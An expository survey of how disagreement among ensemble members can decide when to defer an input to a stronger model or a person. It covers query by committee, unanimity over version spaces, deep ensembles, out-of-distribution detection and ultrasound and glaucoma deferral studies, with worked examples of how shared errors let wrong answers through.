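# Disagreement among ensembles of models as a signal for deferring an input

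## What deferral is, and why disagreement might show when to do it

A fast or inexpensive model can often do the work of a stronger method that takes more time or money. A small language model answers a question for a fraction of the price of a large one, and a neural network can estimate the forces between atoms much faster than the quantum-mechanical calculation it replaces. The lighter model is right most of the time, so using the stronger method on every input is wasteful. With deferral, the lighter model processes each input first, and a rule then determines whether to accept its answer or pass the input to a stronger fallback, such as a larger model, an exact calculation or a person.

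A system has to apply the deferral rule before anyone knows whether the small model's answer is right. A common rule uses the model's own confidence. A classifier (a model that picks one label from a list) normally gives each label a probability. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) analyses a rule that keeps the answer if the highest probability is above a threshold. This takes almost no extra computation, but neural networks often give high probabilities to wrong answers. A system can instead use disagreement as the signal, by running several small models and deferring when their answers differ.

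An ensemble is a set of models, called members, that answer the same input. A disagreement score is a number computed from the members' outputs that rises as they differ more. The rule defers every input whose score is above a chosen threshold, and the deferral rate is the share of inputs deferred. The rest are the kept inputs, where the ensemble's answer stands. An undetected error is a wrong answer on which the ensemble agrees, so the input is kept and nobody reviews it. Work on classifiers that may abstain uses different terms. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), coverage is the share of inputs kept and selective risk is the error rate among them.

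Deferring an input helps only if the cheap model is wrong on it and the fallback is right. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) builds this condition into its deferral rule. Running the ensemble also adds to the cost of every input. If three members each cost a fiftieth as much as the fallback and run one after another, they add 6% of the fallback's cost. At a deferral rate of 20%, the average input then costs 26% of what the fallback alone would. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a deferral rule safe if the probability that an input is both kept and wrong is below some small bound, and adds that a given ensemble may have no safe rule.

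Developers make many small models by distillation, in which they train a student model to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher model. The teacher is then an obvious fallback for the student. A student can match its teacher on nearly everything in a test set and still fail on some rare type of input, with hardly any effect on its average score. Disagreement among several students would reveal such failures if the students failed on different inputs, but not if they all failed on the same inputs in the same way.

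### Why members might differ where they are wrong

All reasonable smooth curves through a set of points run close together near those points. They can differ somewhat in the gaps between points, and beyond the last point they can go almost anywhere. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), on networks for fluid simulation, similarly describes a trained model's uncertainty as small where the model must pass through data, and soon as wide as the whole output range where there are no data. Several networks trained on the same points will therefore agree near them but may differ elsewhere. If they differ on a question with one right answer, at least one of them must be wrong. However, they can also agree and all be wrong.

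*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) gives the example of a training set of photographs in which all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. A classifier that relies on the animal gets every training picture right, and so does one that relies on the background. The two disagree on a picture of a cow in the desert, which is out of distribution, meaning unlike the data the models were trained on. More generally, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain.

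The usual way to get several predictors from one pipeline is to run it several times, with different random starting weights and the data in a different order. Each run ends in a different local minimum of the training loss, so the networks' predictions may differ a good deal for some regions of inputs. These regions typically lie outside the training distribution, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023).

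*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is unpredictability in the thing being predicted. Disagreement among ensemble members should reflect only epistemic uncertainty. For example, members trained on many tosses of a fair coin will all give heads a probability of about 50%. Because they agree, the input is not deferred, which is correct because a stronger model could not predict the toss either.

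The argument can be proved in one setting. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, give the example of a user who asks a program how many painkillers to take, where "don't know" is a far better reply than a wrong number. Their method considers every model in a given class that fits the training data, a set known as the version space, and answers only if all of these models give the same output. If the true rule belongs to the class, it is in the version space because it fits the data, so a unanimous answer must be correct, even for inputs that an adversary picks. The method can also answer inputs that are not among the training examples. In their setting, a program that has learnt to translate "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa" can safely translate "area of Ohio", because every model that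 fits the three known phrases gives the same result for the new one. For the linear models they use, comparing two members drawn suitably at random from the version space is enough to test whether all its members agree.

This proof assumes realizability, meaning that the true rule is among the hypotheses considered, and a check on the whole version space. Ordinary ensembles have neither. An ensemble is a handful of models from one training procedure. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells a parable about an army that trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learnt to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Classifiers tend to find simple boundaries like that. If the same network were trained five times, all five versions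 might well classify by brightness. The version space contains a model that classifies by the tank itself, but the ensemble would not, and all five members would give the same wrong answer on a Soviet tank under cloud.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a related limit. Suppose the answer to a query depends on a hidden fact that no amount of training data gives any information about. If training brings every ensemble member to the best available prediction, they all assign the same probabilities to the possible answers. Disagreement goes to zero, although the answer is as uncertain as before. A confidence rule would catch this input, since the shared prediction is close to 50:50. Young also analyzes a linear model with more parameters than data points. In that model, the members do disagree where data are missing, but the amount of disagreement scales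 with the size of the random starting weights, which the engineer chose. This matters less for deferral, because disagreement still ranks inputs by how far they lie outside the training data, and the engineer can adjust the threshold to the scale.

### Vote share and variance

For answers that come from a list, the simplest score is the vote share, the fraction of members that gave the most popular answer. With members $h_1,\dots,h_k$ and most popular answer $\hat y(x)$ on input $x$, it is

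$$\text{vote}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf 1[h_i(x)=\hat y(x)],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the member gave that answer and 0 if it did not. A low vote share means high disagreement, so the rule defers when the share is at or below a threshold. With few members the score is coarse. Three members that answer yes or no can only produce two thirds or one, which leaves unanimity as the only useful rule.

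For numerical answers the usual score is the variance, the average squared distance of the members' predictions from their mean:

$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(h_i(x)-\bar h(x)\bigr)^2.$$

*Retrainable physics-integrated neural differentiable modeling of sintering across material systems* (2026) computes the mean and variance of predictions from five networks that differ only in their starting weights. It warns that the spread does not automatically give a calibrated interval, so a band of three standard deviations may contain the true value less often than the textbook rate. Anyone setting a deferral threshold therefore needs some inputs with known answers.

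Both scores measure how tightly the answers cluster, and neither uses the correct answer. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that members with highly correlated solutions show a narrow spread even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. For answers from a list, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) show in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* that agreement can be high and wrong only if the wrong answers concentrate on one alternative. They treat repeated answers from one model as independent draws from a distribution, but the algebra also applies to ensemble members that behave like such draws. If the wrong answers spread evenly over two alternatives, a vote share above one half, given enough draws, guarantees that the most popular answer is right. With three alternatives, a share above one third is enough. Yes-or-no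 questions are the worst case because there is only one wrong answer, so any two members that are both wrong agree.

### Voting is not deferring

Voting, the more familiar use of an ensemble, outputs the majority answer on every input and defers none. On a yes-or-no question, the majority answer is correct if more than half the members are right, so voting works best with members that are good on average. Deferral keeps only the answers the members agree on, so it depends on the members disagreeing when any of them is wrong.

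The accuracy of an ensemble's members doesn't determine how well their disagreement catches errors. Suppose a rule defers every input on which two members disagree. If each member is wrong on 40% of inputs, but never on the same ones, the rule defers 80% of the inputs and lets no error through. Now suppose the members answer yes-or-no questions and are both wrong on the same 2% of inputs. They never disagree, so the rule never defers and every error gets through.

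### Three members, yes or no

For example, an ensemble might have three members that answer yes-or-no questions, each wrong on 10% of inputs, and defer any input on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability $0.9^3=0.729$ and all three are wrong with probability $0.1^3=0.001$. The ensemble then keeps 73% of inputs and defers 27%. Of the answers it keeps, $0.001/0.730$, or 0.14%, are wrong.

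Now suppose that all three fail together on 5% of inputs and that their remaining errors are independent. Each member is still wrong on 10% of inputs overall, so on the other 95% it errs with probability $0.05/0.95$, about 5.3%. All three are right on $0.95\times0.947^3$, or 80.8%, of all inputs. The rule also keeps the 5% where they fail together and the 0.01% where all three happen to err separately, so it keeps 85.8% of inputs and defers 14.2%. Of the kept answers, 5.8% are wrong.

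| Per 10,000 inputs | Independent errors | Half of each member's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from each member | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deferred | 2,700 | 1,421 |
| Kept | 7,300 | 8,579 |
| Kept and wrong | 10 | 501 |
| Wrong under a majority vote with no deferral | 280 | 576 |
| Average cost, as a share of using the fallback on every input (members at a fiftieth of its price) | 33% | 20% |

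Shared errors here cut the bill by more than a third but increase undetected errors fiftyfold. The deferral rate alone can't reveal this. Three members with independent errors, each wrong on 5% of inputs, would also defer about 14%, but only 0.015% of their kept answers would be wrong. If the rate drops from 27% to 14%, the members may be better or merely more similar, and an operator needs inputs with known answers to find out which.

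Reliability engineers use the same split for redundant hardware. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes the beta-factor model, in which β is the fraction of a unit's failures that hit all the units at once. Here β is 50%, which is high by their standards. They describe a checklist from an industrial safety standard that gives sensors a β between 1% and 10%. In the three-member example, even raising β from 0 to 10% increases the share of wrong answers among those kept from 0.14% to 1.4%, while the deferral rate falls only from 27% to about 25%.

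Adding members does not remove the shared failures. With ten members and the same 5% of shared failures, the unanimity rule defers 40% of inputs, and 8.3% of the kept answers are wrong, because the extra members make the rule defer more correct answers but none of the shared errors. Voting has a similar limit. If the votes of any two members have correlation γ, then $n$ members count as $n/(1+(n-1)\gamma)$ independent ones by the formula in *Odds Law* (2026), and never more than $1/\gamma$. In the example γ is about 0.47, so three members count as about one and a half, and adding more never raises the count much above two.

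Changing the number of votes required does not reduce the errors that members share, either. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model each member's judgement as a shared component plus a private one, and in their model the voting threshold affects only the private one. If each member is right with probability $p$ and the members' underlying judgements have correlation $\rho$, the error rate of a majority vote cannot fall below $\Phi\bigl(-\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{\rho}\bigr)$ however many members vote, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 90% accuracy and a correlation of one half, this limit is 3.5%.

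So the value of disagreement as a signal depends on how much of their error the members share, which can't be worked out by arithmetic and presumably depends on what they have in common. Networks in a deep ensemble share their training data and differ by chance. Students of one teacher also share the teacher's mistakes. Programs written by separate teams may share little beyond the specification, though some inputs are harder for every team. The eight cases, from query by committee to imitating policies, differ in what the members share and in what the ensemble defers to. They test how often members agree on a wrong answer, and whether disagreement that reveals ordinary mistakes also reveals the failures that distillation can hide.

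## Query by committee: asking the teacher where students differ

Researchers first used disagreement between models to choose training examples. Unlabelled inputs are often easy to get, while each label requires an expert's time or a laboratory test. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, proposed training several students on the labels collected so far, then finding an input for which half of them predict yes and half predict no. A teacher, meaning any source of correct labels, labels that input, and the students are retrained with the new label. As in deferral, inputs on which the models differ go to a source that takes more time or money to consult, but here the label is used to improve the models.

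This analysis draws the students at random from the version space and assumes realizability, meaning that some rule in the class matches the teacher on every input. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) covers the smallest committee, with two members. Inputs arrive one at a time, and for each one the algorithm draws two rules at random from the version space. It skips the input if the two rules agree. Otherwise, it requests the label and removes every rule that contradicts that label.

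### Finding a threshold

Suppose the seeds of some plant germinate only if the soil is at or above a threshold temperature. A grower knows that the threshold lies between 0 and 40°C, with every value equally likely, and wants to predict germination at temperatures spread evenly over the same range. The class contains one rule for each possible threshold. Seeds planted at 8°C fail and seeds planted at 16°C germinate, so the version space now contains only the rules with thresholds between 8 and 16°C. These rules all agree about temperatures below 8°C or above 16°C, and disagree only about temperatures in between.

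A test at 12°C halves the contested interval whatever the result. A test at 9°C would remove seven eighths of it if the seeds germinated, but they are seven times as likely to fail, which would remove only one eighth. If a share $p$ of the version space predicts germination, the expected information from a test is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit for an even split, 0.54 bits for the test at 9°C and zero for a settled temperature. Two random members disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is also highest for an even split, so the two-member algorithm favours informative tests. For most models nobody can calculate how large a part of the version space gives each answer, and Seung and colleagues proposed the committee as a substitute for that calculation.

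Starting from the full 40°C, ten tests at the midpoint shrink the contested interval to 0.04°C, while ten tests at random temperatures leave 6.7°C on average. Each test at a temperature where two random committee members disagree leaves 60% of the interval on average, so ten such tests leave 0.24°C. Most of this gain over random testing comes from skipping settled temperatures, since a test at a random contested temperature leaves two thirds of the interval on average. The committee matters more when the inputs have many features. Freund and colleagues explain that a random input then usually splits the version space very unevenly. Two members rarely disagree about such an input.

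### How fast the error falls

In the seed example, the share of inputs that a random member gets wrong is a third of the contested share. The error therefore falls exponentially with the number of well-chosen tests, but only in proportion to $1/n$ with $n$ random ones. Freund and colleagues prove more generally that the two-member algorithm needs a number of labels that grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$, although it still needs roughly $1/\varepsilon$ unlabelled inputs.

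The theorem requires that the labels contain no noise and that the true rule be drawn at random from a distribution over the class. The algorithm must use that distribution, or one within a constant factor of it. The class must also have a finite VC dimension $d$, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Each query must provide at least a fixed amount of information $g$ on average, whatever the earlier answers were. The paper proves this last condition for perceptrons, which are classifiers with a flat boundary, if the inputs and the possible true rules are spread almost evenly and training starts with a batch of labeled inputs chosen at random.

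The proof compares two rates. With high probability, the labels of $m$ random inputs contain at most about $(d+1)\log_2(em/d)$ bits about the true rule, while $n$ queries bring at least $gn/2$ bits. The queries are among those inputs, so

$$n\le\frac{2(d+1)}{g}\log_2\frac{em}{d}.$$

Queries must therefore become rarer as more inputs arrive, which means the members disagree less often. Under these assumptions, rare disagreement implies a low error rate. The true rule is a random draw from the version space, just like each member, so a member differs from the truth exactly as often as two members differ from each other. The algorithm can therefore stop after a long enough run of agreement. For a target error of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, an algorithm that has used ten labels stops after the members agree on about 900 inputs in a row. In ordinary ensembles, the deferral rate doesn't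 give an estimate of the error rate, as the three-member example showed.

Always choosing the most informative query can leave part of the problem unlearned. Freund and colleagues give an example with two unknown thresholds, which could be for wheat and maize. A grower who tested only wheat, each time at its midpoint, would gain one bit per test but learn nothing about maize. Query by committee avoids this by taking its queries from the natural stream of inputs. Once the wheat interval is short, the members rarely disagree about wheat, so nearly all the queries concern maize. The drawback is that the wait for each query grows in inverse proportion to the error. When the contested interval is down to 0.24°C, the two members disagree on about one input in 500.

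### Answering only when every rule agrees

After training, a learner can use the same version space to decide which inputs to answer. Under realizability, the version space contains the true rule, so any answer that all its rules agree on is correct.

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, used this argument before query by committee existed. Their learner acquires a complicated concept, such as who counts as a dependent for income tax, in parts and keeps a list of every formula that still fits each part. It answers only if all the listed formulas agree, and otherwise returns "I don't know". Rivest and Sloan point out that a program that always returns "I don't know" is also perfectly reliable, so a guarantee against errors is worth little without a limit on how often the program abstains.

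El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, worked out such limits. They first prove that no rule that guarantees zero errors can keep more inputs than the unanimity rule. If a classifier answers a contested input, some rule that fits all the data gives the opposite answer, and that rule could be the true one. For a class of $|F|$ rules and $m$ random training examples, the share of inputs kept is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at least

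$$1-\frac{1}{m}\left(|F|\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and $\delta$ of 5%, this guarantees that the classifier keeps at least 93% of inputs. By a standard bound, any single rule that fits the same examples would answer every input with an error rate of at most 0.1%. Removing those errors may therefore mean deferring up to 7% of inputs. The deferral bound is much larger than the error bound because it grows with the number of rules, while the error bound grows only with the logarithm of that number. The paper also constructs classes for which the deferral bound cannot be much improved.

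For infinite classes of classifiers, the unanimity rule may accept no inputs. In the paper's example, inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with a straight boundary between them. A new point on an arc sticks out beyond the line joining its labelled neighbours, so some straight boundary fits all the labels but puts the new point on the wrong side. The boundaries that fit the labels therefore disagree on every new input, however many examples the classifier has seen, even though a single fitted boundary would soon classify almost every input correctly.

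For less awkward data, such as inputs from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussian clusters, the deferral rate of a linear classifier is at most about $(\log m)^{d^2}/m$ for $d$ features, which falls to zero as $m$ grows. Ignoring constants, this bound is 3.6% for two features and a million examples. For three features and the same number of examples, it is far above 1 and therefore uninformative, although the actual deferral rate could be much lower. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012), in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*, later proved that, under realizability, fast rates for this kind of abstention carry over to choosing which labels to request.

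Khani and colleagues measured how often their unanimity method defers on GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography paired with formal database queries. They trained on 600 questions and tested on the other 280. The method returned a complete query for 59% of the test questions and made no mistakes, leaving the remaining 41% for a person or another program. The data violated their modelling assumptions, so their proof doesn't guarantee this perfect score. The best parser at the time had a precision and recall of 91.1%, though they caution that the figures are not quite comparable. They also found that requesting labels only for questions that earlier labels did not already determine halved the number of labels needed.

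### When the assumptions fail

**Noisy labels.** Suppose the true germination threshold is 14°C, but the grower mistakes a weed for a seedling and records germination at 12°C. The version space shrinks to thresholds between 8 and 12°C, which excludes the true one. Every remaining rule now wrongly predicts germination at 13°C. Query by committee would not correct the mistake, because its members all agree at 13°C and it never requests a label there.

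One remedy is to keep rules that contradict a few of the labels. Khani and colleagues do this by allowing for a fixed number of mistakes in the training data. This enlarges the version space, so its members all agree on fewer inputs. In the faster linear version of their method, any such allowance lets every model shift slightly in all directions, so there is no input on which all the models agree. For GeoQuery, they instead dropped the training examples that the linear model could not fit.

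Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, keep every rule whose training error is close to the lowest, and answer only if all of these rules agree. The allowed gap has to be large. For a single threshold, 10,000 random labels and $\delta$ of 5%, their formula keeps every rule within 21 percentage points of the lowest training error. In the seed example, this would defer about 41% of inputs even if all the labels were right, compared with about 0.02% for the noise-free rule. For practical use, they approximate the method with support vector machines, a common type of classifier. On medical data, this approximation consistently did better than deferring the inputs closest to the decision boundary.

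When the true rule is outside the class, the guarantee of Wiener and El-Yaniv is also weaker. With high probability, a kept answer matches that of the best rule in the class, which may be wrong. Suppose soil above 36°C kills the seeds. No single threshold can describe this, and the best one still predicts germination at 38°C. After one success at 16°C, every rule in the version space predicts germination there too, so the ensemble keeps the input and gives a wrong answer. Random tests would land above 36°C one time in ten, and a failure there would contradict every threshold that fits the other results. Query by committee never tests those temperatures, so it never collects this evidence that the class is wrong.

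A committee uses a few members in place of the whole version space, so it can miss errors. In the earlier clean case, the contested interval runs from 8 to 16°C and the true threshold is 14°C. If two random members have thresholds of 10 and 11°C, they disagree only between 10 and 11°C. Between 11 and 14°C, both wrongly predict germination. The whole version space would have deferred all of these inputs.

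The average over all possible true thresholds and random members follows from the spacing of random points on a line. The table gives this average for 10,000 inputs, of which 2,000 are contested.

| Members drawn at random | Deferred | Kept and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 667 |
| 2 | 667 | 333 |
| 5 | 1,333 | 95 |
| 10 | 1,636 | 30 |
| Whole version space | 2,000 | 0 |

Two members therefore miss half the errors that one member would make alone, even though all the other assumptions hold. Adding members helps a lot, because ten members are all wrong on the same input only if the true threshold lies to one side of all ten of their thresholds.

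Some methods check the whole version space without sampling many members. El-Yaniv and Wiener add the new input to the training data with one label, test whether any rule in the class fits, and then repeat the test with the other label. If both labels fit, the input is contested. For linear classifiers, both tests are fast. Khani and colleagues need only two members because they compare numerical outputs before rounding, and two random linear models almost surely give different numbers on a contested input. Rounding to a yes-or-no answer would hide most of these differences, as it does for the thresholds of 10 and 11°C.

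Ordinary training does not draw members evenly from the version space either. A program that always puts the threshold midway between the warmest failure and the coldest success would return 12°C every time, so ten copies would be no better than one. Neural networks trained from different random starting weights fall somewhere between identical copies and independent draws, and the theory does not determine where. Freund and colleagues also left open the case where the teacher's answers are random, which matters for policies that imitate a demonstrator over time.

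## Deep ensembles of image classifiers

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed a way to build an ensemble of neural networks. All the members have the same architecture and train on the whole training set. They differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Each network gives a probability to every possible label, and the ensemble's prediction is the average of these probabilities. The paper recommends five members.

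Many older ensembles trained each member on a random resample of the training data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a single network's top answer was wrong for 22.2% of images. Averaging the predictions of five networks reduced this to 19.1%, and averaging ten reduced it to 18.7%.

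The paper also tested networks trained on handwritten digits on pictures of letters, for which any answer is wrong. The averaged probabilities became less confident on letters as the ensemble grew, so a confidence threshold removed more of them. The paper suggests passing such inputs to a person. However, the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1 and so had the features they used to recognise that digit.

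### Why different starts lead to different functions

Training runs from different starting weights reliably end in different minima of the loss, according to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024). Networks with different weights can still make the same predictions, because reordering a network's internal units changes its weights but not the function it computes.

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) measured disagreement by counting the test images to which two networks gave different labels. Snapshots from one training run mostly agreed. Networks trained from different starting weights disagreed much more, although they were about equally accurate. They also made variants of a trained network by switching off random units or sampling new weights near the old ones. At the same accuracy, these variants disagreed with the original less often than separately trained networks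 did. The gap was larger for harder tasks and more powerful networks.

The more accurate two networks are, the less they can disagree. Two networks that are each 90% accurate can differ on at most 20% of images, so Fort and colleagues divide the disagreement rate by the error rate before comparing networks. Networks with a high ratio can still share errors. If two 90% accurate networks disagree on 12% of yes-or-no questions, they are both wrong on another 4%.

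### Separating disagreement from doubt

An averaged prediction can be uncertain because every member is unsure, or because the members are sure of different answers. A standard decomposition separates the two. Let $p_m$ be the probabilities from member $m$, let $\bar p$ be their average over $M$ members, and let $H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$ be the entropy, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the labels. Then

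$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{ensemble entropy}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

The mutual information $I$ isolates disagreement. It is zero if all members give the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The table gives all three scores, in bits, for two members that answer a yes-or-no question.

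| Probability of "yes" from each member | Ensemble entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

In the first three rows the averaged prediction is 50:50, so ensemble entropy is the same in all three. Mutual information is high only in the first row, where each member is confident. In the third row the members vote for different answers, so a unanimity rule would defer the input, but the mutual information is close to zero. In the last row ensemble entropy and average entropy are at their lowest and mutual information is zero, so a threshold on any of the three would tend to keep the input, even if the right answer is "no" and the members are all confidently wrong.

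### Does disagreement detect unfamiliar images?

Deep ensembles are better than single networks at flagging unfamiliar images. Many researchers attribute this to disagreement among the members, arguing that training constrains them less on inputs farther from the training data. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) tested this explanation with five ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. It used nine sets of unfamiliar images, including nature photographs from iNaturalist, frames from colonoscopy videos and random noise.

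They compared scores by the false-positive rate, the share of unfamiliar images kept when the threshold is set to keep 95% of familiar ones. The unfamiliar images belong to none of the 200 classes, so each one kept is an undetected error.

| Score | Unfamiliar images kept, mean of nine sets | Kept, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one network | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| Mutual information, five networks | 78.8% | 90.1% |
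| Ensemble entropy, five networks | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Average entropy, five networks | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| Energy, one network | 47.7% | 46.2% |
| Average energy, five networks | 43.4% | 40.1% |

Disagreement alone detected unfamiliar images less well than the entropy of one network's predictions. Xia and Bouganis explain that the members' predictions tended to become uncertain together on these images, which keeps mutual information low, as in the third row of the earlier table. They conclude that ensembles help because the members' uncertainty scores are wrong on different images, so averaging the scores cancels some of the errors. The energy score uses a network's raw outputs, before the network converts them to probabilities. With this score, one network did better than five did with any entropy-based score, and used a fifth of the computation.

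Mutual information did best on one set, ImageNet-O, whose creators picked images that a trained network classified confidently. A confidence rule is weakest on such images. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members were individually more confident on them and so could disagree more. Disagreement may therefore catch some of a single network's confident errors, even though it is a poor general detector.

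Abe, Buchanan and colleagues reached a similar result in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), with variance as the disagreement score. The members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, which showed the same classes as the training data but came from other sources. However, among images on which the members were equally unsure on average, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones, so it adds little information about whether an image is unfamiliar once the average uncertainty is known.

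An identity in the same paper helps to explain why. The Brier score $B$ is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, and

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}B(p_m)-B(\bar p)=\text{variance of the members' predictions}.$$

The variance on an image therefore equals the error that averaging removes, but it doesn't determine the error that remains. A larger network can remove much of the same error. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network. The ensemble and the wider network both had a Brier score of 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on unfamiliar ones. They also improved on a single small network for mostly the same images, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.76. An operator may therefore do as well using one larger model's confidence as using several small models, although Abe and colleagues note that it isn't always easy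 to train a single model that matches an ensemble.

Mutual information does better in some later tests. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) compares a deep ensemble with a kind that needs fewer resources, using small photographs from CIFAR-100 as the familiar images and from CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar ones. Mean mutual information was 3.2 times higher on unfamiliar images for the deep ensemble and 3.4 times higher for the other, and the paper concludes that it is the more informative score for this task. A ratio of means does not give the error rate at a threshold, because the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images can still overlap.

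*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compares three measures of disagreement by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With ImageNet as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, mutual information scored 0.876 or 0.935, depending on how the members were made, and the other two measures scored between 0.721 and 0.894. On ImageNet-O, mutual information was again the best of the three but scored only 0.711 or 0.789. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) gives the same ranking and extends it to CIFAR-10. This doesn't contradict the finding that plain entropy does better, because the comparison is between measures of disagreement and the members were variants of a single trained network. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) describes mutual information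 as promising but not optimal, and proposes measuring disagreement in the largest raw output instead, which fits the good results of the energy score.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises a more basic objection. With unlimited training data, only one setting of the weights remains plausible, so disagreement disappears even on classes that the data never contained. In the paper's example, a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks approximates the range of weights consistent with the data. As the training set grew, the classifier became worse at flagging unfamiliar images and approached the performance of a single model.

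Another experiment in that paper suggests how ensemble members could share an error. The researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and its internal features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on those features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training more networks on the same three classes would not require them to learn the difference either, so the members of such an ensemble might well all classify a dog as a cat.

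### Deferring scans to doctors

A classifier also makes mistakes on familiar images, so detecting unfamiliar ones is only part of deferral. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) tested a five-member ensemble on 5,000 ultrasound images, of which 3,574 showed cancer. Its rule sends an image to a radiologist if the mutual information is high or the averaged probability of cancer is in a middle range. Otherwise, it recommends a biopsy or suggests that none is needed.

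The rule sent 31.1% of images to a radiologist and wrongly cleared 14 cancers, or 0.39%. In these 14 cases, all the members gave similarly low probabilities of cancer. When the researchers replaced mutual information with the confidence of the averaged prediction, the system deferred 32.3% of images and cleared 0.14% of cancers. With variance, it deferred 30.0% and cleared 0.22%. The numbers of missed cancers are small and their confidence intervals overlap. The scores differed more clearly in how well they ranked errors. Averaged over all possible deferral rates, 4.5% of the kept answers were wrong with mutual information, 3.6% with variance and 3.1% with confidence.

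Sadib and colleagues then applied a fixed rule to 614 images from another collection. They had set its disagreement threshold to defer half of the original images, and it deferred 83.7% of the new ones. The ensemble was also much less accurate on the new images, so deferring more of them was appropriate, but a system that defers so many saves little work.

An alternative is learned deferral, in which a classifier has an extra "defer" output and learns during training when to use it. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two such methods with five that defer when an uncertainty score is high. The task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed the disease. The study used 70% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. All the methods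 used ResNet-50. The ensemble had ten networks, and its uncertainty score was the variance of their probabilities.

The researchers raised the deferral rate step by step and measured balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes, on the images that were not deferred. Balanced accuracy should rise if a method defers its mistakes. With the two learned methods, it rose at first, then fell beyond deferral rates of about 15% for one and 40% for the other. One of them had learnt to defer mostly diseased eyes, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Small changes in the penalty for deferral also caused large jumps in the deferral rate, which made both methods hard to adjust.

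Three of the uncertainty methods improved steadily as they deferred more images: the confidence of a single network, a network with a learned probability distribution over its weights, and SWAG, which samples several sets of weights from around the end of one training run. When the researchers added noise to the images, only the last two still did so. The results therefore favour uncertainty scores over learned deferral, but much of the support comes from methods other than the deep ensemble. Fort and colleagues had found that members sampled in a similar way to SWAG's make very similar predictions, yet SWAG gave the best results on corrupted images, so greater variety among members did not lead to better deferral here.

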